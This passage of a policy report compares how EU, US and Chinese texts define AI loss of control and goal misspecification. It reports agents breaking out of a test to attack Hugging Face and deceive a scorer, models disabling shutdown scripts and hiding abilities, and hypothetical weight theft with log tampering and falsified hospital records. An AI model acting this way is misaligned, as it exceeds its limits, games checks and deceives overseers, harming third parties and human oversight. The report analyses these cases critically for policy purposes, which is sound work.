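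The drafters were cautious with the more dramatic terms. In an appendix on model tendencies, they put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks and listed them with ordinary faults such as unreliable performance and discriminatory bias. The glossary defines deception mainly by its effect, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a developer does not have to establish that a model meant to deceive anyone.

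The Code's security rules come closer to describing an AI rebellion. They define "insider threats" to include hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" that have access to sensitive resources. One example is a model that takes its own weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A model that copied its weights to an outside computer might continue to run there, outside its developer's control. Signatories must plan their security against such models as well as disgruntled employees and spies.

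Before releasing a model, a signatory must write scenarios of how people might lose control of it, test what it can do and tends to do, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The signatory must also define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

For example, a developer might decide that a model reaches the next level when it can switch off its own monitoring in half of all trials. A new model that does this in 45 per cent of trials has not reached that level. But the Code requires a safety margin, because testers may not have brought out the model's full ability and safeguards may stop working. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer would have to treat the level as reached.

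A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include removing training data that might lead a model to misrepresent its reasoning, and defending against a model that can subvert its other safeguards.

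The signatory must explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models. The report must state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the signatory must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report if a near miss seriously undermines the case for release, even though the AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights by the model itself, the signatory must report it within five days.

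Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still meet its duties under the act another way. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, the kind of discretion Carey criticised. The Commission can question their choices, and it has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

### Three states and one template

California's legislators took the term from a different source. In 2024 they debated SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. A State Assembly committee analysis called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The same phrase appears in a June 2024 open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, which goes on to mention human extinction.

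Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a group of experts. The group's final report emphasised growing evidence of severe risks, including "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", according to the bill author's statement in a California Legislature analysis of the successor bill, SB 53. Legislators put nearly the same words into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

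In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), legislators expressed concern about "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The first two are plainly malicious uses, so loss of control must be the malfunction, which makes it a systemic accident.

The operative provisions are less consistent. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

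- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item normally involves people misusing AI as a tool. In the other two, the AI is the actor, and "evade" suggests a creature escaping its maker. The comparison with human crimes gives legislators a familiar way to describe the harm, but it doesn't make the model a legal person, and all the duties fall on the developer.

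Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and two of the four kinds directly concern control. One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", though the law does not define "loss of control". The other is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Developers must report such deception even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

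Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that the company uses internally and that might get around oversight. These developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of those internal risks.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definitions without the explanation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity. Legislators then amended it to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), reduces the finding that mentioned malfunctions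 and loss of control to a concern that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". Yet Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically.

Illinois went further and left out findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts with its title and definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents are the same whether legislators told a story about malfunctions, a vaguer story, or none.

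The states differ more over deadlines and checks. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require disclosure within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois addresses this by requiring independent audits, the first state to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must examine the developer's compliance every year, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. But developers write their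 own frameworks, so one with a weak framework might still pass.

As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois law does not require developers to have a published framework until 2028.

### Proposals in Washington

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a broader definition in Congress on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, alters its safety constraints without authorisation, or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior", which includes an AI hiding its capabilities or objectives from people. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would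 have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The first part of this definition, read literally, covers trivial faults. A chatbot that replies in English after its operator told it to use French has behaved contrary to its instructions. The part about subverting shutdown is much narrower and comes close to describing an AI that rebels against human control.

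Three proposals from 2026, none of which is law, focus on the powers of a regulator: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As Transformer describes it, that liability depends on the model doing something the developer didn't intend, which could result from a fault or from something like rebellion.

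The White House has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will largely determine how closely the auditors examine models that act outside their developers' intent.

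An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name does not by itself alter any company's duties. It may still confuse readers of official warnings, because federal documents now also use the term for ordinary software such as spam filters. Many researchers' arguments about losing control concern superintelligence in the older sense, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

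### Rebel, fault or outcome

The definitions with settled wording differ most in how much harm they require.

| Text and term | What the AI must do | What harm must follow | What duty results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: loss of control | No particular act, as long as people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut it down | None | Assess the risk, and proceed only if it is acceptable |
| State laws: catastrophic risk | Evade the control of its developer or user (one of three routes) | A foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large developers publish a framework and summaries of their assessments |
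| State laws: loss of control as an incident | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| State laws: deception as an incident | Deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test | None, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased | Report within the same deadlines |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: loss-of-control scenario | Act against its instructions, alter its constraints or subvert oversight | None | Federal testing before deployment |

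Suppose a coding model that a developer uses internally copies its weights to a rented server and edits the activity log to hide this. Engineers find the copy two days later and delete it, and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report a serious breach. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition would also apply if the model had evaded the company's oversight.

The state laws might not apply. They cover stolen weights and loss of control only if either results in death or injury. The remaining clause, on deception, would require the developer to report the edited log only if the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did.

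The Bletchley Declaration and recital 110 describe loss of control as a fault, since they call the problems of control "unintended". The EU Code describes it as an outcome, then lists causes that include both faults and rebellious behaviour. The state laws cover the rebellious behaviour of evading control and deceiving the developer, but the incident they call "loss of control" is an outcome with no stated cause. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition starts with faults and ends with resistance to shutdown.

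Defining loss of control by its outcome means regulators and courts do not have to decide whether a machine has aims. The Code could therefore require developers to prepare for loss of control without settling that dispute. But the outcome does not show what to fix. A broken stop command needs a repair, while a model that resists the command may need different training. The Code addresses this by listing possible causes, but the state laws leave the analysis to developers.

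### Does talk of catastrophe distort policy?

Critics object that official warnings about losing control draw attention away from harms people already suffer. After the Bletchley summit, the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, published one expert's argument that deepfakes in elections and biased outputs were "more urgent to address than possible, but still distant, risks" from the creation of AGI.

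This is only partly fair as criticism of the declaration. The declaration does not mention AGI, and governments listed fairness, bias and privacy among the "critically important" issues. In its comment, CSER welcomed that list and pointed out that such problems arise in a huge range of systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable communities.

The objection is stronger against the state laws. A threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, excludes nearly all the harm that AI does to individuals. None of the definitions in the table covers a woman who loses a job offer because of biased software. The timing of EU rules also seems to support the critics, although the reasons legislators gave for delaying the duties on hiring software had nothing to do with the systemic-risk rules. Those duties will not start until December 2027, while duties on systemic risk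 have applied since August 2025.

Defenders of these clauses reply that the danger is real and the burden is light. The SB 53 author's statement relied on the experts' finding that evidence of severe harm was growing. The law mainly requires disclosure, and legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. They also acknowledged that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking more care than the law requires.

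The defenders' position grew stronger in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, showing that capable models can already behave in unintended ways. But the break-ins caused far less harm than the state laws' threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That high threshold makes the laws easy for developers to accept, and it also means that many early warnings may never reach a regulator.

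## Do official documents name the risk of giving an AI the wrong goal?

An AI under human control can still do harm by successfully pursuing the objective it was given, if that objective differs from what its designers want. Researchers call this problem goal misspecification, and the idea is decades older than any law on AI.

### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also considered an army that wanted a machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The army would have to train the machine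 on war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. In his account, disaster requires both an incomplete statement of the purpose and a failure to correct it in time. He thought people would likely fail to correct it because machines work much faster than people can follow, and an off switch is little help to an operator who cannot tell when to use it. He compared this operator to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his limbs send no signals about their position.

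Wiener also found this danger in fiction. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200. He receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. The charm grants exactly what he asked for, and the harm involves no rebellion. In 2017, the European Parliament chose Frankenstein rather than a story like this. Wiener took rebellion seriously too, citing the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people, but the factory and war game examples don't depend on rebellion.

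### A hospital that cuts its waiting times on paper

Let U(x) stand for how much the designers value an outcome x. They can rarely write U down in full, so they give the system a measurable stand-in, R(x), and the system searches for the outcome with the highest R. This works well as long as R and U rise together. Harm follows when the system finds and exploits an outcome with a high R and a low U, which researchers call "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". A more capable system is more likely to find such an outcome because it can search through more possibilities.

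Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to the schedules and records of its emergency department and tells it to cut the recorded waiting time. This time runs from a patient's arrival until their status changes from "waiting" to "in assessment". Patients wait an hour on average. The agent could shorten real waits by reorganising the shifts. It could also change every patient's status after 10 minutes, whether or not anyone has seen them.

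| Option | Recorded wait, which the agent is told to cut (R) | Real wait, which the hospital cares about (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Reorganise the shifts | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Reclassify patients | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |

The agent reclassifies the patients because 10 is lower than 45. Better shifts would have saved each patient 15 minutes, which would add up to 50 hours of waiting a day if the department treats 200 people. Things get worse when staff believe the record. Managers may remove a nurse from a shift that seems to run smoothly, and a doctor may overlook a patient with internal bleeding because the screen shows that someone is already assessing them.

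People, too, can meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. In the early 2000s, the English health service set hospitals a four-hour target for emergency care. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting it, because the four hours began only when a patient entered the building.

Small changes to the example turn it into other kinds of failure. If the software crashes and loses patients' names, that is a malfunction, and fixing it makes the agent better at its task. In the original example, nothing is broken, and a better agent would only reclassify people faster. If a manager hoping to earn a bonus tells the agent to falsify the record, that is misuse, because a person wants the false figure.

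In goal misgeneralisation, the designers supply a correct training signal, but the system learns a different goal from it. They might train the agent on actual waiting times, measured by observers, in hospitals where everyone waits in one room. The agent learns to empty that room. In a new hospital, it moves patients into a corridor, where they wait just as long. Training in more varied hospitals might help, but rewriting the goal would not, because the goal was already correct. An outsider who sees only a false record or a crowded corridor cannot tell which failure caused it without knowing what signal the designers used in training.

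### Which legal definitions cover the hospital

| Legal concept | Does it cover the reclassifying agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk system | Perhaps, with duties from December 2027 | The high-risk list includes emergency patient triage, but an agent that only manages records may fall outside it |
| EU AI Act: intended purpose | It depends on the sales material | The agent succeeds at "lower recorded waits" and fails at "shorter waits" |
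| EU AI Act: serious incident | Only if a patient dies or suffers serious harm | Needlessly long waits are not enough |
| EU Code: loss of control | No | Staff can still redirect, change or stop the agent |
| US state laws: catastrophic risk | No | The harm is too small, and the agent does not evade its developer or user |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: loss-of-control scenario | Probably not | The agent follows its instructions, though a court might treat a false record as subverting oversight |
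| EU Product Liability Directive | If a patient is injured and the software is defective | A manufacturer could reply that the hospital wrote the instruction |

Most of these definitions depend on severe injury or on an AI that disobeys. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows the problem most clearly, because its definition starts from behaviour contrary to instructions, whereas the fault in this case lies in the instruction this agent was given.

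The AI Act's risk-management duty under Article 9 has the best chance of preventing the harm, assuming the agent counts as high-risk. A careful provider could foresee that the agent would manipulate the record, because hospitals have done similar things. But the provider also has to test the system against metrics chosen in advance. If it picks the recorded waiting time, the agent will pass easily by manipulating the record, which is the fault the test was meant to find. Article 14 also requires that human supervisors be able to spot anomalies, but a fall in the recorded wait from 60 minutes to 10 looks like success.

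### Where the name appears

Two reports from Barack Obama's White House in October 2016 described the risk well. Both came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across federal agencies. According to Nextgov's *Preparing policy for AI-driven tech* (2016), one of them, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave the example of a house-cleaning robot that breaks belongings or throws out valuables because these are shortcuts to "its prime directive of efficiency". A cleaning robot was also the main example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published in June 2016 by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, which helped to make "reward hacking" a standard term.

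The other report, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), named "goal misspecification" as one of the reasons AI is hard to make safe. It explained that human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the goals people program may differ from the ones they intended. It also called for research on value alignment, which means making an AI's aims match human values.

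Officials had consulted people who worked on the problem, through a workshop on safety and control in June 2016 and a call for written submissions. One submission came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising" and welcomed the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. But both reports concerned research and policy within government, and neither placed a duty on any company.

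The British government's *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit, discussed the subject in terms of loss of control. It said people could lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI, or because AI systems acted to reduce human control. A wrongly written goal could contribute to either, but it can also do harm while people keep full control, as in the hospital case.

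Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report with the backing of about 30 governments. Its first edition, in January 2025, defined goal misspecification in a glossary. The 2026 edition, which the Center for American Progress quotes, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misalignment comes under malfunctions, "where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Systemic risks, such as mass job losses, arise when AI spreads widely through society. This meaning of "systemic" differs from those used in finance and in the AI Act.

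Classifying misalignment as a malfunction makes sense if the categories are based on intent, because nobody intends the harm. But the word "malfunction" suggests a broken part, and the hospital's agent has none. The harm may also be predictable to anyone who has thought about how people meet targets.

| Text | How it refers to the risk | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US research plan, 2016 | Names goal misspecification and value alignment | No developer; it guides federal research |
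| US *Preparing for the Future* report, 2016 | Describes a robot that takes harmful shortcuts | Nobody |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Discusses loss of control | Nobody |
| AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | Mentions "alignment with human intent" | Nobody directly; it guides how courts read the act |
| EU Code, 2025 | Lists "misalignment with human intent" | Companies that sign it, as one way of meeting duties under the act |
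| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Counts misalignment as a malfunction | Nobody |

Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 uses the terms "misspecified", "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "value alignment". The clearest official description of the risk of giving an AI the wrong goal is in a ten-year-old research plan that no company has to follow.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

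In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted that the models had been told to hack but had not been told to go outside the test.

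The most detailed account of the agents' reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another safety group spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which they had not intended. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

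Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into their targets. From a paper about the test, they also inferred that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. To deceive the scorer, they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how it worked. METR used an AI tool to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. For about 60 per cent, the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30 per cent, finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

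These motives differ slightly from the one Hugging Face described. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. Many of these agents, however, had already decided that their question had no answer, so they looked for a way to pass without one.

In the terms used for the hospital, U was an honest measurement of the models' skill and R was a passing score. A pass with a forged flag achieves R without U. OpenAI's written instructions were sound, even though this looks like goal misspecification. OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents also understood that the attack was out of bounds. One described it as "outside intended scope" but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its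 peers were doing the same.

If the agents had a wrong goal, it probably came from their training. OpenAI may have rewarded passing scores regardless of how a model achieved them, which would be goal misspecification. Or the rewards may have been accurate and the models may have learned to pursue scores anyway, which would be goal misgeneralisation. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

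Score-seeking also doesn't explain some of the behaviour. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. The AI tool identified helping peers as a motive in 21 of the 100 agents it classified. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain why they volunteered.

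METR's figures on motives are rough. The records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check the motive labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of this analysis, was also one of the two models behind the attack. The conclusion that agents knew they were breaking the rules is better supported, because in several cases the investigators could quote agents acknowledging it in their own reasoning.

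The Hugging Face attack was the largest of several such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic had disclosed that agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What California blames

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the creature-rebellion story. The introduction dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. According to Bonta, the company missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face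 told it days later.

Under the coding rule this is a systemic accident, and the account identifies the people responsible. Bonta sued under California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not under SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, whose definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury. Bonta seeks court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and Xinhua reports that it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court orders would matter far more, unless the court counted violations differently, such as by the number of customers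 misled.

METR examined what the agents were trying to achieve, and the terms of its review excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Bonta's case about the same event is mainly about those safeguards. His account suggests stronger isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI says it is already introducing. METR's suggests fixing the test, which included impossible tasks, and whatever taught the models to prioritize passing so heavily. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' goal, so Bonta has good reason to put it first, but it would not stop the models from trying to cheat.

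Bonta comes close to describing goal misspecification in saying that the models take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". The same sentence says that they do not behave predictably. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, unless Bonta means that OpenAI could foresee trouble but not its form. METR's findings would support a stronger argument, that cheating is a predictable response when developers reward models for passing and then give them tasks they cannot honestly pass. To prove this argument, Bonta would need evidence about how OpenAI trained the models, but the complaint accuses the company of withholding detailed information about its incidents.

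OpenAI uses different vocabulary. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri on efforts to address "misaligned model activity". Pusateri said the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also mentioned a new framework for identifying when agents act in ways that don't match the company's instructions or goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face matched neither, but the hospital's agent would follow its instructions exactly, so a monitor that compared behaviour only with instructions would miss it.

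### Does the risk need a name in law?

A lawyer could reasonably argue that existing rules already cover this risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to deal with foreseeable risks that arise when people use a system as intended, and a badly chosen goal is such a risk. The EU Code lists "misalignment with human intent" as a possible source of systemic risk. Broad wording also lasts longer, because a law that named one mechanism might not cover the next one. Companies could also spend years in court arguing over whether a goal was "misspecified" or the model had learned it badly.

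This reply is strongest for the most advanced models. A developer that signed the Code could hardly ignore a model's tendency to cheat on tests, whatever caused it. The reply is weaker for the hospital, whose agent is a system built on a model. The Code's safety chapter, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, applies to advanced models and not to such systems. Its glossary also doesn't define misalignment, and "human intent" could mean either what the hospital asked for or what it wanted. The agent was aligned with the first but not the second, and goal misspecification is the gap between them.

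Aviation law shows that a general duty and a named mechanism can work together. Aircraft makers have a broad duty to build safe aircraft, and US airworthiness rules also require makers of large aircraft to evaluate the structure for metal fatigue by name. Naming fatigue matters because a new wing can pass an ordinary strength test and still crack after thousands of flights, so fatigue needs a separate test.

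Goal misspecification also needs its own test, because a system that exploits its measure of success will score well on that measure. The test needs a second measure that the system can neither see nor change. Hospital staff could time a random sample of 100 patients each week and compare the average with the recorded one. If the real average were 60 minutes and the recorded average were 10, staff would discover the fault in the first week. For agents like OpenAI's, testers could include tasks they know are impossible. An agent that doesn't cheat will fail all of them, so any pass means either that the agent cheated or that the testers were wrong about the task.

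If the risk had a name, companies would know what to record in incident reports. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents does not separate those in which an agent chased a score from those that followed a software fault or had some other cause. A report could state what the people in charge wanted, what they told the system to do, how they measured success, and whether the system scored well. METR has urged companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR also wants deeper investigations of the most serious ones, preferably by independent researchers, into the agents' motives and how training and deployment produced them. If companies used the same categories, regulators could compare their reports.

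The effect on liability would depend on who chose the goal. A developer sets the rewards in training, a provider may build a target into its product, and a customer may write the final instruction. If the hospital's software came with recorded waiting time as its target, the provider would be the obvious party to sue. If the hospital wrote the target itself, an injured patient would have a better claim against the hospital, although the provider might still be at fault for not warning the hospital. A manufacturer would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have known of the defect, because Wiener described the problem in 1960 and the US government named it in 2016.

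Defendants could also use the name. A provider might blame every bad result on the customer's instructions, and a developer might present misspecified goals as an unsolved, industry-wide problem, much as Pusateri did with misalignment. A legal definition would therefore have to come with a duty to test for the problem, because the definition alone would give companies no new reason to prevent the harm.

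## Which failure stories do strategies outside Europe and the United States tell?

Chinese officials have written more directly than European or American legislators about AI agents that cheat to finish a task. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, a Chinese standards committee warned that a model might break rules, take resources without permission and deceive its testers to reach a goal. The committee's guidance is not binding, and neither are India's AI guidelines or most African strategies. Governments in Asia and Africa also write at length about their fear of having too little AI or depending on foreigners for it.

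### China: from a self-aware machine to a rule-breaking agent

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan opened by describing AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It acknowledged that China trailed developed countries in original research and advanced chips. A short passage on risk said that AI might change employment, strain law and social ethics, and invade privacy. The passage described no one who intends these harms, so the coding rule classifies it as a systemic accident. The plan imposed no duties on companies, but it set 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws and ethical norms.

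TC260 is the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned, under "ethical risks", that AI might one day copy itself, "become self-aware" and start "attempting to seize control from humans". This is a creature-rebellion story, much more explicit than the European Parliament's reference to Frankenstein.

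The proposed remedy is small by comparison. A table at the end lists technical countermeasures for each risk. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Those controls would do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory before it was deployed.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and added a principle on preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote its advice that people should keep "the final decision-making authority" and that developers should build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a system's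 level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

Chinese experts disagree about how much weight to give the new principle. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. But the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority. The report acknowledged the risk but considered it unlikely to happen soon.

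After the break-ins of summer 2026, the danger no longer looked remote. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as an information technology that has flaws, a tool that people can misuse, and a science of imitating and extending human intelligence that can disrupt society and might even escape human control. These descriptions closely match the three failure stories.

The document also no longer treats all of the control problem as a distant risk. It lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the ordinary safety flaws of models, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. To complete a task, a model may get round its protections, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The reported examples include models that disabled a shutdown script and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The document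 names no company, but the last example matches the Hugging Face attack.

In the 2024 account, a machine seeks power because it has become self-aware, whereas in the 2026 account an agent breaks rules because it is trying to finish its work. The later account is closer to describing goal misspecification, but it places the fault in how the agent pursues its goal rather than in the goal itself, as when an agent may launch a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task. The hospital agent that reclassifies waiting patients would not fit this description if it had permission to edit the records, because it would break no rule.

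### What binds Chinese companies

China's binding rules on AI mostly concern the content it generates. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert the state, among other things. The measures treat the provider as the producer of the content, so a company cannot escape responsibility simply because a user asked for it. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file metadata.

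Under China's binding content rules, a company can break the law if its chatbot produces an unlabelled fake photograph of a flood. Those rules do not cover a model that hides dangerous abilities from testers, although the framework describes that problem in detail. Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

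The frameworks can still lead to binding rules. Four months after the first version, the committee published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards took effect within the following year. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

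Loss of control has moved more slowly from guidance into law. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks more closely, but it does not require developers to keep control of their models. The closest follow-up is on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is turning its principle of human control into rules that leave decisions with the user, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists agents among the subjects of new rules in 2026. An agent that spends money without asking its owner is a more limited problem than a model that resists its developer, though building systems to ask permission routinely would help with both.

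Courts may fill part of the gap. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion by the Supreme People's Court on generative AI. Under the opinion, a software provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But according to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. The European Parliament reasoned similarly in 2017 when it made trainers more responsible for more autonomous robots.

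### India, Japan and South Korea

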